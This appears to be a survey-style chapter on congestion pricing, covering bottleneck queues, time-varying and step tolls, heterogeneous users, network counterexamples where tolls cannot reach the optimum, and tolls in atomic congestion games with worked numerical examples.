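The cost of waiting doesn't appear in this formula. If waiting cost 2 a minute instead of 1, the longest wait would be 12 minutes instead of 24, but it would still cost 24. Knockaert, Verhoef and Rouwendal (2010), in *Bottleneck Congestion*, explain that the queue's length adjusts to cancel out the change. But the model requires waiting to cost more than being early, because otherwise a mass of agents would join at once.

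Now suppose the planner charges each job a toll based on when it finishes. The toll is zero at 11:12, rises by 0.5 a minute to 24 at noon, then falls by 2 a minute to zero at 12:12. If the jobs join at one a minute, none waits, and the cost of earliness or lateness plus the toll is 24 throughout the hour. No job can lower its cost by changing when it finishes, so this is an equilibrium. The jobs finish at the same times as before and each still bears a cost of 24, but the 720 previously lost to waiting is now toll revenue.

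According to Boyles and colleagues, a toll only transfers money, whereas time spent in a queue is lost. Refunding 12 per job would halve every job's cost. The refund must not depend on when a job runs, or it would change the incentives the toll creates.

This is also a marginal-cost toll. Without queues, the total cost of earliness and lateness is 0.2·N², which is 720 for 60 jobs, and one more job adds about 24. A job that finishes at 11:12 already incurs a cost of 24 by being 48 minutes early, so its toll is zero, while a job that finishes at noon has no earliness or lateness cost and pays a toll of 24.

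The toll works by varying over time. A constant charge all day would not change when these jobs run, because each must run at some point and would face the same charge whenever it ran. If the planner sets the toll at half the right level throughout, half the queueing remains and the saving is 360. A toll that is too high drives jobs away from noon and leaves the machine idle at the most useful time.

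The saving is larger when agents want to finish at different times. Suppose the preferred finishing times of the 60 jobs are spread evenly over 50 minutes. The machine is then only slightly overloaded, and unavoidable earliness and lateness cost 120 in total. But because each agent tries to get its job in just ahead of the others, the wait still reaches 24 minutes and queueing still costs 720. The total cost is therefore seven times the cost with the right toll. Jalota and colleagues note that this ratio can be arbitrarily large when preferences are evenly spread, whereas it is always two when all agents prefer the same time.

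### Who gains when agents differ?

Identical agents are equally well off with and without the toll, so they all gain from any refund. When agents differ, the toll may leave some better or worse off even before the planner refunds the money. Without a toll, the jobs that finish closest to noon are those for which waiting does little harm compared with being early, whereas with the toll they are those for which being early does the most harm.

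The 60 jobs in the table are in two groups of 30. One group has the original costs of 1 for waiting, 0.5 for earliness and 2 for lateness. The other group's costs vary from row to row, and in each case the planner uses the toll that removes the queue.

| Costs of the other group (waiting, early, late) | Cost per job without a toll (original, other) | Cost with the toll | Cost after an equal refund |
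|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25, 1 | 18, 12 | 18, 12 | 10.5, 4.5 |
| 5, 0.5, 2 | 14.4, 24 | 24, 24 | 12, 12 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 24, 48 | 24, 36 | 9, 21 |

When commuters differ only in their costs of earliness and lateness, the toll at each moment equals the cost of the wait it replaces, and nobody's cost changes before the refund. *Queue replacement principle for corridor problems with heterogeneous commuters* (2022) extends this equality to several bottlenecks along a corridor, under certain conditions. If the planner tolls only some of the bottlenecks, the queues there disappear, while the other queues and each commuter's cost stay the same.

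When jobs differ only in their cost of waiting, the toll leaves the patient ones worse off. Without a toll, they get the best finishing times by waiting, which is a small burden for them. With the toll, everyone has to pay money for those times, so the patient jobs lose their advantage. In *Congestion tolling in the bottleneck model with heterogeneous values of time*, van den Berg and Verhoef (2011) also find that users with low values of time lose. Users with high values gain slightly in their model, because trips are optional and the toll keeps some of the others away.

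In the last row, all three costs are twice as high for the other group. Before the toll, both groups finish throughout the hour. The toll removes the queue and, as on Pigou's links, leads the agents to sort themselves. The high-cost jobs move into the middle half hour, which reduces the total cost of earliness and lateness from 1,080 to 900. The high-cost jobs gain 12 each, and the original jobs lose nothing.

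An equal refund makes everyone better off in all three rows, but it does not always do so. Suppose only 15 jobs have the original waiting cost of 1 and the other 45 have a waiting cost of 5. The toll raises the cost borne by the 15 patient jobs from 9.6 to 24, and a refund of 12 reduces this only to 12, so they are still worse off. Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey reach the same conclusion for the morning commute in *The Welfare Effects Of Congestion Tolls With Heterogeneous Commuters*. The toll tends to benefit drivers with high costs of travel time and of arriving early or late, and others can lose even with an equal refund.

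When there are many types of drivers, those with the lowest values do not necessarily lose the most. *Why Congestion Tolling could be Good for the Consumer* (van den Berg and Verhoef, 2010) simulates 9,000 drivers at a bottleneck with a capacity of 3,600 cars an hour. The cost of being early ranges from €2 to €8 an hour, and the value of time is 1.01 to 3.01 times that cost. Before any refund, the best toll lowers costs for 55% of the drivers and also lowers the average cost.

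The biggest losers in this simulation have an average cost of earliness, about €5 an hour, and a value of time only slightly higher. Without the toll, they arrive on time after a long wait. With it, they arrive halfway between the edge and the centre of the peak and pay an average toll. Drivers with the lowest cost of earliness and value of time also arrive on time without the toll, but with it they move to the edge of the peak, where the toll is zero and being early costs them little. In this simulation 55% of drivers gain, but the share depends heavily on the population. It falls to 39% when the cost of earliness varies less and rises to 66% when the ratio of that cost to the value of time varies less.

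These comparisons assume that agents reach the equilibrium. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner, 2026) proves that this equilibrium is unstable under a broad class of day-to-day adjustments, even when agents' differences make it unique.

### Is one toll for everyone enough?

The toll in each row of the table is anonymous, since it depends only on when a job finishes. Arnott and Kraus (1997), in *When are Anonymous Congestion Charges Consistent with Marginal Cost Pricing?*, show that anonymous tolls work in general if the planner can vary the toll freely over time and different users behave identically while using the facility. Kido and Masuda (2010), in *Second-Best Congestion Pricing and User Heterogeneity in Static Transportation Networks*, write that type-dependent pricing then "does not outperform" an anonymous toll.

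Each minute of the machine's capacity is a slot for one job, so a job that takes the noon slot keeps the others out of it, whoever the job belongs to. The cost it imposes on them therefore depends on the slot and not on the job's own costs. The best assignment of jobs to slots solves a linear programme like the one for steady flows, and the toll for each slot is the price of that slot's limit. The planner doesn't have to treat delays as fixed here, because without a queue the travel time equals the free travel time at any rate up to capacity.

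The slots also show why users must behave identically. If some jobs occupy the machine for two minutes and others for one, a single price per job cannot reflect how much machine time each takes from the others. A price per minute would be more natural.

The conflict between the delay optimum and the value-weighted optimum is milder here than for steady flows, because the toll removes all waiting and so leaves no queueing time to count under either measure. The planner's objective still matters for who finishes early or late. The toll gives the times near noon to the jobs for which missing noon costs the most money, but a planner who counted everyone's early minutes equally would have no reason to prefer that order to any other.

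Arnott and Kraus find that if the planner can't vary the toll freely, the best anonymous charge follows Ramsey pricing. Ramsey prices differ from marginal cost, most of all for users whose demand responds least to price. Differences among agents then matter for efficiency, because the same charge applies at moments, and therefore to agents, with different marginal costs.

### Tolls that change in steps

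A toll that changes every minute is hard for drivers to follow, so real toll schedules usually have a few fixed levels. The simplest is a single charge that applies during part of the peak. Knockaert and colleagues give formulas for the best single charge when agents are identical. For the 60 jobs, the best charge is 12, half the highest level of the continuous toll, and it applies from 22.4 minutes before noon until 5.6 minutes after.

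The charge divides the jobs into three groups. The first 24 finish before it begins, the next 28 pay it, and the last 8 all join at the moment it ends and go through in random order. A queue builds up and clears once before the charge begins and once while it applies, and the last 8 jobs form a third queue when it ends. Each job's cost, including any toll, is 23.2 on average. Excluding toll payments, the total cost is 1,056. This saves 384, or 53% of what the continuous toll saves.

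More steps bring the saving closer to the maximum. According to Jalota and colleagues, the best toll with m steps in Laih's 1994 model removes m/(m + 1) of the queueing that a continuous toll could remove. For the 60 jobs, this would be 360 with one step, 480 with two and 540 with three. The one-step figure is below 384 because Laih assumes that a step toll leaves each user's cost unchanged. Xiao, Qian and Zhang (2010), in *The Morning Commute Problem with Coarse Toll and Nonidentical Commuters*, argue that this assumption is generally wrong. In their model, the best single-step toll leaves every commuter better off before any refund, even if their values of time differ. Commuters with middling values are the most easily hurt if the charge is set too high.

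When a toll is about to drop late in a rush hour, a driver may slow down or stop before the toll point to wait for the lower charge, blocking others who would have paid. *Step tolling with bottleneck queuing congestion* (Lindsey, van den Berg and Verhoef, 2012) compares three models of step tolls and finds that this braking reduces the gain from tolling by 14% to 21%. *Coarse Tolling with Heterogeneous Preferences* (van den Berg, 2013) shows that braking most harms users with low values of time who can't easily arrive late, such as people on low incomes with a strict starting time. A job that delays its request until a price drops would not block a machine in the same way if other jobs could go ahead of it.

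A planner could get the same saving as the single-step toll without charging anyone. Knockaert and colleagues suggest barring a set group of users from the middle of the peak, for instance by licence plate number, and alternating the groups from day to day. In the example, the planner would bar 32 of the 60 jobs from the 28-minute window. If users are identical and the number of trips is fixed, everyone gains over time. But the rule doesn't account for how much each user would lose by being barred, so it lacks the sorting that makes a toll valuable when users differ.

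A charge that never changes can still help if agents have an alternative, because some of them will choose to stay away. Jalota and colleagues study drivers who can switch to public transport, and compare the flat toll that raises the most revenue with tolls that vary freely. Unless public transport is much less attractive than driving, the total cost under the flat toll is at most twice the minimum. In numerical studies based on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and New York City, it was at most 8% to 25% above the minimum for realistic settings. These results depend on drivers being able to switch to public transport, so they don't show that a flat toll helps when all 60 jobs have to use the same machine.

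### From one bottleneck to a network

In a network, agents choose a route as well as a time, and traffic leaving one link can cause a queue on the next. Frascaria and Olver (2019), in *Algorithms for flows over time with scheduling costs*, consider identical agents who share an origin, destination and preferred arrival time. They prove that an optimal flow in which nobody waits on the way always exists, and that time-varying tolls on the links make this flow an equilibrium.

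The simplest case adds a second machine to the example. It also completes one job a minute, but a slow connection adds 8 minutes to each job's travel time. Frascaria and Olver's method sets a limit C on each job's total penalty for travel, earliness and lateness, and uses each route at full capacity whenever that limit allows. The lowest limit that leaves time for all 60 jobs is C = 16. The first machine can then complete 40 jobs, from 32 minutes before noon to 8 minutes after. On the second machine, travel takes up 8 of the 16, so results can arrive only from 16 minutes before noon to 4 minutes after, which is enough time for the other 20 jobs.

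Each job's toll is 16 minus its other costs, so every job's total cost is 16. For a job that finishes at noon, the toll is 16 on the first machine and 8 on the second. Jobs at the start or end of each machine's period have no toll. The tolls raise 400 in total, the same amount that would be lost in queues without them.

In larger networks the routes can share links, and adding a route may mean cancelling some of the flow on an earlier one. The method finds the routes in order of travel time, taking into account the capacity that earlier routes have used, and Frascaria and Olver prove that the resulting flow never exceeds any link's capacity. To set the tolls, let R_v(t) be a lower limit on the cost that an agent at junction v at time t still has to bear. If a link from v to w has a free travel time of τ and each minute of travel costs α, the toll for entering it at time t is

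R_v(t) − R_w(t + τ) − ατ,

or zero if this is negative. An agent that crosses the link reduces its remaining cost from R_v(t) to R_w(t + τ), and the toll takes whatever part of that reduction the travel itself has not already cost. For the single machine, R is 24 at the start and equals the cost of earliness or lateness at the end. The formula then gives the original toll, which reaches 24 at noon.

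These tolls make the optimal flow an equilibrium. They are high enough that an agent's total cost would be at least C even if it had the network to itself and could enter any link at any time. In the optimal flow, each agent's total cost is exactly C, so none can lower it by changing its trip. The same tolls may also permit other equilibria.

The main practical difficulty is that the optimal flow can be extremely complicated. In some networks, the number of pieces needed to describe it grows exponentially with the network's size, which makes the toll schedule complicated too. Yang and Meng had earlier avoided continuous time by dividing the day into short intervals, copying the network for each interval and obtaining the tolls from a linear programme. This method is simpler, but it only approximates the continuous-time solution, and the programme grows as the intervals get shorter.

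Frascaria and Olver's construction also covers agents who can't choose when to leave. If they set out at a fixed rate and want to arrive as soon as possible, similar tolls make them wait at the origin instead of in queues along the way. In some other networks, even the best flow contains queues, so the tolls have to preserve the right amount of waiting.

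## Why can tolls fail when agents have different destinations?

When all agents share a destination and wait in Vickrey queues, time-varying tolls can make the best flow an equilibrium, and that flow never takes an agent past the destination and back. With several destinations, the best flow may need some agents to pass their own destination and come back, because the queue they form on the way delays other traffic at a useful moment. No toll can make them do this, since an agent that has reached its destination can stop there. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2025), in *Are System Optimal Dynamic Flows Implementable by Tolls?*, construct a network where the best flow requires such a detour even though all agents value delay alike.

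### Five groups on seven links

Every link in the network is a Vickrey queue. The parameter ε is a travel time of at most one minute, and the parameter M sets how long two of the groups keep arriving.

| Link | Free travel time (minutes) | Capacity per minute |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 6 |
| A to B | 2 − ε | 2 |
| B to C | ε | 2 |
| C to A | 4 | unlimited |
| T to C | 1 | 1 |
| C to D | 1 | 1 |
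| D to E | ε | 1 |

| Group | Trip | Sets out between minutes | Rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S to A | 0 and 1 | 6 |
| 2 | A to D | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 | D to E | 7 and 10 + M | 1 |
| 4 | T to E | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 5 | B to C | 9 and 13 + M | 2 |

The links from A to B, B to C and C to A form a loop that takes 6 minutes without queues. Each group has only one route to its destination, apart from trips round this loop, so tolls can affect only who goes round the loop and when.

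Groups 3 and 5 are long streams that exactly fill the links they use. If any other traffic joins group 3 on the link from D to E, a queue forms and cannot shrink until the stream ends, so everyone who arrives in the meantime has to wait. The same is true of group 5 on the link from B to C.

### What happens without tolls

Without tolls, nobody goes round the loop, because it takes at least 6 minutes and queues on the direct routes never add more than one minute. Group 1 finishes its trip at A by minute 2. Group 2 sets out from A on an empty link and reaches C between minutes 4 and 5. Its traffic arrives at twice the rate the link from C to D can carry, so one unit is still waiting at minute 5, when group 4 starts to join the queue behind it.

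Group 4 therefore reaches D between minutes 7 and 8, a minute later than it would have on an empty link. Group 3 has already started to arrive there, so during that minute traffic enters the link from D to E at twice its capacity. Every member of group 3 who arrives from minute 8 onwards waits one minute.

The order of traffic at C causes all this delay. If group 4 went ahead of group 2, it would clear D just before group 3 started. Group 2 could arrive later without harming anyone else, since its trip ends at D.

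### A loop that saves time

Group 1 can delay group 2 by the right amount. Group 1 reaches A between minutes 1 and 2, at 6 units of traffic a minute. If it continues towards B, on a link that carries only 2 units a minute, 4 units are waiting by minute 2. Group 2 joins behind them, waits 2 minutes and reaches C between minutes 6 and 7.

By then group 4 has entered the link from C to D without waiting. It passes D between minutes 6 and 7, just before group 3 arrives. Group 2 clears the link from B to C by minute 7, two minutes before group 5 needs it. Group 1 goes round the whole loop and returns to A between minutes 7 and 10.

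The table compares the two flows for M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Each figure is the group's total delay in minutes, including free travel time.

| Group | Everyone goes straight | Group 1 goes round the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 48 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 103.53 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Total | 122.12 | 64.12 |

For any M and ε, the loop changes the total delay by 42 − M, so it saves time when M is more than 42. Graf and colleagues prove that an optimal flow exists for every M and ε, but they don't need to find it, because its total delay is at most that of the loop flow.

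### Why no toll produces the loop

Group 1's destination is A, so no non-negative toll can make its members continue around the loop after they reach it. Raising the toll on the link from S to A makes no difference, because every member of group 1 has to use that link.

Even if a planner finds another equally good flow in which group 1 stops at A, group 2 will reach C between minutes 4 and 5. Groups 2 and 4 both have to travel beyond C, so a high toll on the link from C to D can send some of their members round the loop. Those members then come back through the link from B to C after minute 9, when group 5 is filling it.

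Suppose an amount y of group 2's two units goes round the loop once, where y is between 0 and 1, and the rest goes straight on. The queue ahead of group 4 is now 1 − y instead of 1, so each later member of group 3 waits 1 − y minutes. On the link from B to C, the returning traffic creates a queue of y. That link serves 2 a minute, so each later member of group 5 waits y/2 minutes. Group 3 arrives at 1 a minute and group 5 at 2 a minute, which means that the two streams together lose

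1·(1 − y) + 2·(y/2) = 1

minute of delay for every minute they last. The toll can move the loss from one stream to the other, but it cannot reduce it.

Graf and colleagues give a looser bound that holds for every split of groups 2 and 4. If at least 7/8 of group 2 and 3/4 of group 4 go straight on from C, then at least a quarter of a unit of group 4 reaches D after minute 7, and every member of group 3 waits at least a quarter of a minute from minute 10. If either share is smaller, at least a quarter of a unit goes round the loop, and every member of group 5 waits at least an eighth of a minute from minute 13. Group 5 arrives at twice the rate of group 3, so the loss is at least M/4 in both cases.

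In the loop flow, groups 3 and 5 never wait, and the other three groups have a total delay of at most 62 minutes. The loop flow is therefore better than every implementable flow once M exceeds 248. The optimum is at least as good as the loop flow, so tolls cannot produce it either.

### How large can the gap get?

The price of stability achievable by tolls is the total delay of the best implementable flow divided by the total delay of the delay optimum, in the worst case over all networks. For steady flows it is 1, because some set of tolls always produces the delay optimum.

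For networks with queues and several destinations, Graf and colleagues show that the ratio has no upper limit. In the loop flow, group 3 has a total delay of (3 + M)ε and group 5 has 2(4 + M)ε. Let C now stand for a fixed bound on the delay of the other three groups, such as 62. The total delay of the loop flow is then at most

C + (11 + 3M)ε,

whereas every implementable flow has a total delay of at least M/4. If ε = 1/M, the first expression becomes C + 3 + 11/M, which stays close to 65 as M grows, while M/4 grows without limit. For M = 10,000, the best implementable flow already has at least 38 times the delay of the loop flow.

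The ratio gets this large only because the long streams use links that take almost no time to cross when empty. If ε = 1, these streams take at least 11 + 3M minutes in any flow, and going straight adds only about M minutes. For large M, the untolled flow then has at most about a third more delay than the optimum.

### Why does this not happen with steady flows?

When flows are steady, stopping traffic from going round a loop reduces the load on some links and increases it on none. Total delay falls, so a delay optimum never contains such a loop. With queues, reducing traffic on one link also lets other traffic reach later links sooner. If group 1 stops at A, the link from A to B is less congested, but group 2 then reaches C sooner and delays group 4.

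In the loop flow, a member of group 1 that continues past A therefore helps the others more than it harms them when M is large. Its marginal-cost toll would be negative, so the planner would have to pay the agent.

This kind of benefit can't occur when all agents share a destination, even if they start from many places. To prove this, Graf and colleagues take a flow in which some agents pass the destination and return, and let those agents stop when they first arrive. The remaining traffic then moves at least as fast as before. If agents still on the road waited at each junction until their old departure times, everyone else's trip would be unchanged, and total delay would be lower.

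The model does not let agents wait at junctions, so the proof then releases all waiting traffic at once. This never reduces the number of agents that have reached the destination by any given time. With one destination, that number determines the total delay, regardless of who arrives first. In the five-group network, the order matters because releasing group 2 early puts it ahead of group 4, which still has to get from D to E before group 3 arrives.

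The proof also requires that extra traffic never makes a link faster. Graf and colleagues give an example where everyone has the same destination but one link gets faster as more traffic uses it, like a path through snow that walkers tread down. A small early group can help a large later group by using the link twice, which cuts total delay from 18 to 17.5. No toll can produce this flow, because the small group would have to leave its destination and come back.

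With several destinations, it is harder to tell which flows tolls can produce. Traffic can pass through another group's destination without difficulty, as group 4 does at D. But tolls cannot produce some flows in which nobody passes through their own destination. Graf and colleagues' 2026 paper on dynamic tolls describes two groups that start at the same point and each travel to their own destination by way of the other's. Every link takes one minute, however much traffic it carries. If the groups value delay alike, no tolls can sustain this flow, because both groups could go straight to their destinations using only links that the flow already uses at those times. No planner would want this flow, but in the five-group network the flow that tolls cannot produce is the optimum.

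### Letting group 2 wait

The example assumes that agents set out at fixed times and cannot wait at junctions. If group 2 could wait at A, it would not need group 1's queue to delay it. A toll on the link from A to B could be 4 at minute 2, fall by 1 a minute until minute 4, and then fall by 2 a minute to zero at minute 5. Each member of group 2 would then have the same total cost whenever it entered the link between minutes 2 and 5, counting the wait at A, the toll and the queue at C.

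Entering between minutes 4 and 5 is therefore an equilibrium for group 2, which reaches C at the same time as in the loop flow. Group 1 stops at A. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, total delay is 22.12 minutes, including the time spent waiting at A, compared with 64.12 minutes in the loop flow.

This calculation applies only to the five-group network. Frascaria and Olver's theorem on the choice of departure time assumes that agents share an origin and a destination, so it doesn't show that waiting would solve the problem in other networks. The assumption also matters in computing, where a system can often delay a job before it joins a queue.

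### Paying agents or charging them to stop

If tolls could be negative, the planner could pay group 1 to go round the loop. A member that reaches A at minute 1 would lose 6 minutes, and one that reaches it at minute 2 would lose 8 because it also has to queue. A payment on the link from A to B that rises from 6 to 8 over that minute would compensate them exactly, at a total cost of 42. Only group 1 can be at A then, so the payment can be the same for everyone on the link.

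For M = 100, a charge of 0.5 on the link from D to E would raise 52, more than enough to cover the payments. The charge would not change anyone's route because groups 3 and 4 have no alternative to that link. Nearly every member of group 3 would save a minute in return for the charge. Group 2 would still be worse off by 2 minutes per agent unless the planner compensated it too.

The planner could also produce the loop flow by charging agents for ending their trip, but the model allows tolls only on links. Suppose anyone who finished at A between minutes 1 and 2 had to pay 8. Group 1 would go round the loop to avoid the charge and finish without paying when it returned. Nobody would pay the charge, but the members of group 1 would lose 7 minutes each on average and get nothing for it.

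A theorem in the 2026 paper by Graf and colleagues suggests that exit charges could help more widely. It applies to networks with several destinations when the flow uses no link leaving any of them. Tolls can implement such a flow if it contains no loops that take zero time and if the optimization problem with travel times frozen at their values in the target flow has suitable dual prices. If each trip ended with a short exit link that the planner could toll, no flow would have to use a link leaving a destination. It is not yet known when these prices exist in networks with several destinations.

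### Tolls that depend on the destination

Tolls in this model are anonymous, but charging each group a different toll would do no better in the five-group network. Even with no toll, group 1 would not spend 6 minutes going round the loop. The bound of M/4 applies to every flow in which group 1 stops at A, whatever the other groups pay. For the same reason, giving the groups different values of time would not help, as long as everyone placed some value on time.

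In 1998, Byung-Wook Wie and Roger Tobin showed that tolls that depend on the agent's destination can produce an optimal flow in a network with changing traffic. Graf and colleagues point out that this result applies only to users with the same value of time and only in Wie and Tobin's own traffic model. Wie and Tobin's proof requires the rate at which traffic leaves a link to vary smoothly, and a Vickrey queue does not meet this condition. Their result is therefore compatible with the counterexample, and their tolls do not solve the problem it shows.

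### Dividing time into steps

Graf and colleagues note that Yang and Meng's method, which copies the network for each short time interval, turns the toll problem into one about steady flows. Tolls can therefore produce the optimum of the copied network, even when agents have different destinations.

The copied network probably avoids the failure because it treats waiting differently. In such a network, a link connects a place at one time to a place at a later time, so its travel time is fixed. If agents can also wait, staying where they are for one interval is another link, and tolls can give them a reason to use it. Group 2 could then wait at A without group 1's help. In a Vickrey queue, agents wait only when other traffic is ahead of them. Tolls computed on a copied network may therefore work there but not produce the same flow in a system with first-in, first-out queues.

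### How typical is the failure?

The theorem proves that tolls can fail, but not how often they do. The network depends on precise timing and on two long streams that use all the capacity of their links. If group 3 arrived at 0.9 a minute instead of 1, the queue at D in the untolled flow would clear by minute 17 and would delay group 3 by about 4 minutes in total, however large M was. Sending group 1 round the loop would then no longer be worthwhile, because it adds 42 minutes to that group's delay.

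## What changes when a few operators control most of the agents?

The results for steady flows assume that each agent is too small to affect congestion by itself. That assumption fails for a delivery company with thousands of vans, or an AI company whose agents send most of the requests to a shared model. Such an operator already accounts for the delay its agents cause one another, so the usual marginal-cost toll charges it a second time for that delay. A smaller anonymous toll can still produce the delay optimum if operators can divide their traffic among routes. When agents are few and indivisible, the optimum may be only one of several equilibria, and the bad ones are much harder to rule out.

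### How much delay does an operator already count?

Suppose an operator controls an amount y of the traffic on a link with load x. If it adds a little more, its own total delay grows at the rate l(x) + y·l'(x), because the new traffic is delayed and also slows the operator's other agents. The total delay for all traffic grows at the rate l(x) + x·l'(x). The toll only needs to equal the difference, (x − y)·l'(x), which is the delay the new traffic causes for everyone else.

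If two operators hold 70% and 30% of a link's traffic, the marginal-cost charge is 0.3·x·l'(x) for the larger one and 0.7·x·l'(x) for the smaller one. On Pigou's link 1, at the optimal load of 0.5, these charges are 0.15 and 0.35. The larger operator pays less because it already bears more of the delay it causes, not because it gets a volume discount.

The table shows the result for Pigou's two links, with delays x and 1, when every operator values a unit of delay at 1.

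| Who controls the traffic | Total delay without a toll | Total delay with a toll of 0.5 | Toll that gives the optimum of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible agents | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One operator with 70%, negligible agents with 30% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Two operators with 70% and 30% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| One operator with everything | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 |

With two operators and no toll, the smaller one puts all its traffic on link 1. The larger one puts only half of its traffic there, because more would slow its own agents too much. The load on link 1 is 0.65, already fairly close to the optimum. A planner who overlooked this and charged a toll of 0.5 would reduce the load to 1/3 and make total delay slightly higher than with no toll.

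### One toll for operators of different sizes

An anonymous toll can suit both operators, even though their charges of 0.15 and 0.35 differ. Those charges assume that the operators divide link 1 in the ratio 70 to 30, but the delay optimum requires only that half of all traffic uses it. At a toll of 0.25, each operator puts 0.25 on link 1 and causes the other the same extra delay, so the same charge is right for both. The larger operator's agents have an average delay of 0.82 and the smaller operator's 0.58, because the larger one sends a greater share of its traffic by the slower route.

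Swamy, in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, proves that anonymous tolls can make the delay optimum an equilibrium for any number of operators, even if they value delay differently and have different origins and destinations. The proof adapts the linear programme that gives the tolls for negligible agents, with each link's delay frozen at its target value. To the value-weighted delay that the programme minimises, Swamy adds a term for each operator on each link:

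v·l'(u)·y²/2,

where v is the operator's value of time, u is the target load and y is the operator's own traffic there. This term grows at the rate v·l'(u)·y, which is the cost of the delay that an extra unit causes the operator's other agents. The programme therefore weighs the same costs as the operator does, and the prices of the load limits are again the tolls. The problem is now convex instead of linear, but a computer can still solve it efficiently.

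For the two operators above, the programme gives the toll of 0.25. If the larger operator valued delay at 2 instead of 1, the toll would be 1/3. The larger operator would then put 1/3 of a unit on link 1 and the smaller one 1/6. The method also applies when operators share the network with negligible agents, who have no extra term.

Under the tolls in Swamy's theorem, the optimum is an equilibrium. On parallel links it is the only one, but larger networks can have several, even when all operators share an origin and a destination. The theorem also assumes that the tolls are fixed. If they adapt, an operator large enough to affect a toll may change its routing to influence the price.

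A planner that controls some of the traffic can also reduce delay by choosing that traffic's routes. If it controls 30% of the traffic on Pigou's links and sends all of it over link 2, negligible agents put the remaining 0.7 on link 1. Total delay falls from 1 to 0.79 without any toll, and a planner that controls half the traffic reaches the optimum. Swamy shows that combining control with tolls also limits what agents pay. When everyone shares an origin and a destination, a planner that controls a share α of the traffic can produce the optimum with no agent paying more than the average optimal delay divided by α. No such limit holds when the planner controls no traffic.

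### When agents cannot divide their traffic

A lorry has to take one road, and a computing job may have to run on one machine. Each such agent adds a whole unit to the load wherever it goes. If a link has x users, the last one to join raises the delay of the other x − 1 from l(x − 1) to l(x), so the marginal-cost toll is

(x − 1)·(l(x) − l(x − 1)).

An agent's delay plus this toll equals the amount its presence adds to total delay. An agent that lowers this sum by moving therefore lowers total delay by the same amount. No move can lower total delay at the optimum, so the optimum is an equilibrium. But an allocation can also be an equilibrium when two moves made together would reduce total delay, as long as no single move would.

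*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two users, where each link's delay equals the number of users on it. The worst equilibrium has a total delay of 2 without tolls and 6 with marginal-cost tolls. These totals arise if each user has a direct link to the destination and a detour of three links, the last of which is the other user's direct link. If both users take their detours, each link carries at most one user, so neither pays a toll and each has a delay of 3.

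The users can leave the bad equilibrium only if one of them goes back to its own direct link, which it would then share with the other user. It would have a delay of 2 and pay a toll of 1, which is no better than the detour. Without the toll, it would have only the delay of 2, so the users would never both stay on their detours.

### One good equilibrium or all of them?

*On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* (Fotakis, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, 2010) distinguishes weakly optimal tolls, under which at least one equilibrium minimises total delay, from strongly optimal tolls, under which every equilibrium does. The distinction matters less when each agent is negligible, because the loads are then usually the same in every equilibrium under given tolls.

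Fotakis and colleagues study indivisible agents who value delay differently. They prove that when all agents start from the same place, weakly optimal tolls exist, which make the optimum an equilibrium but may leave worse equilibria too. They also find games on parallel links, with delays linear in the load, where no strongly optimal tolls exist to exclude those worse equilibria. They report a sharp contrast with agents who value delay alike. Differing valuations can therefore prevent tolls from guaranteeing the optimum when agents are indivisible, though not when each agent is negligible.

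With weakly optimal tolls, a planner could recommend the optimal routes, and no agent would gain by being the only one to ignore the advice. If agents choose routes without such coordination, the planner needs a limit on how bad any equilibrium can be.

### What can a toll guarantee in the worst case?

The price of anarchy is the largest possible ratio, over all games of a given kind, of the total delay at an equilibrium to the smallest possible total delay. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos were the first to study how tolls affect it when agents are indivisible. They considered delays that are a constant plus a multiple of the load, for which the price of anarchy without tolls is 2.5. Fixed tolls computed from the whole game reduce it to 2. Fixed local tolls, which depend only on each link's own delay function, reduce it to 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15.

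Paccagnan and colleagues calculated the best possible values for local tolls. The table lists these and other results by the highest power of the load in the delay functions. All assume that agents value delay equally.

| Highest power of load | No toll | Tolls using the whole game | Best local toll | Best fixed local toll | Marginal-cost toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
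| 2 | 9.58 | 5 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 13.00 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 15 | 15.55 | 18.36 | 57.36 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 52 | 55.45 | 89.41 | 391.00 |

The marginal-cost toll is worse than no toll in every row, although it always makes the best equilibrium optimal. Local tolls do nearly as well as tolls that use the whole game. If a link's delay is ax² + bx + c, even a fixed toll of 3a guarantees that no equilibrium has more than 16/3 times the optimal delay, compared with 9.58 times without tolls.

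Local tolls don't improve the guarantee in one common situation, where each agent picks one machine from those it can use and all the machines are identical, with delays linear in the load. Every machine then has the same local toll schedule. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that the worst known example of this kind keeps both its bad equilibrium and its optimum under any such toll, so the ratio stays at about 2.01.

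### Why the guarantee stops at 2

A price of anarchy of 2 may seem a poor result for a toll that uses information about the whole game. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, prove that the limit comes from the difficulty of the underlying problem. Even a controller who could assign every agent to a route would find it NP-hard to guarantee a total delay within a smaller factor of the optimum. When every link has the delay function l, this factor is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

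E[P·l(P)] / (x·l(x)),

where P is a random load that follows a Poisson distribution with mean x and E denotes the average. If l(x) = x, the average of P² is x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x. It is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2.

When many agents choose independently among many links, the load on each link is roughly Poisson. With an average of one agent per link, perfect coordination would put one on each. Independent choices leave some links empty and crowd others, which doubles the total delay. The hardness proof constructs games in which agents either coordinate on a low-delay allocation or end up with a high-delay one, and the ratio between the two delays is this factor.

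Paccagnan and Gairing also show how to compute tolls that come as close to the factor as the planner likes. They let agents divide their traffic, replace each link's total delay with its average under a Poisson load, and derive the tolls from the solution to the resulting convex problem. The guarantee holds for every equilibrium, and also for agents who keep changing routes, as long as their average regret becomes small. In the worst case, a planner who can only set tolls therefore does as well as any efficient algorithm with complete control.

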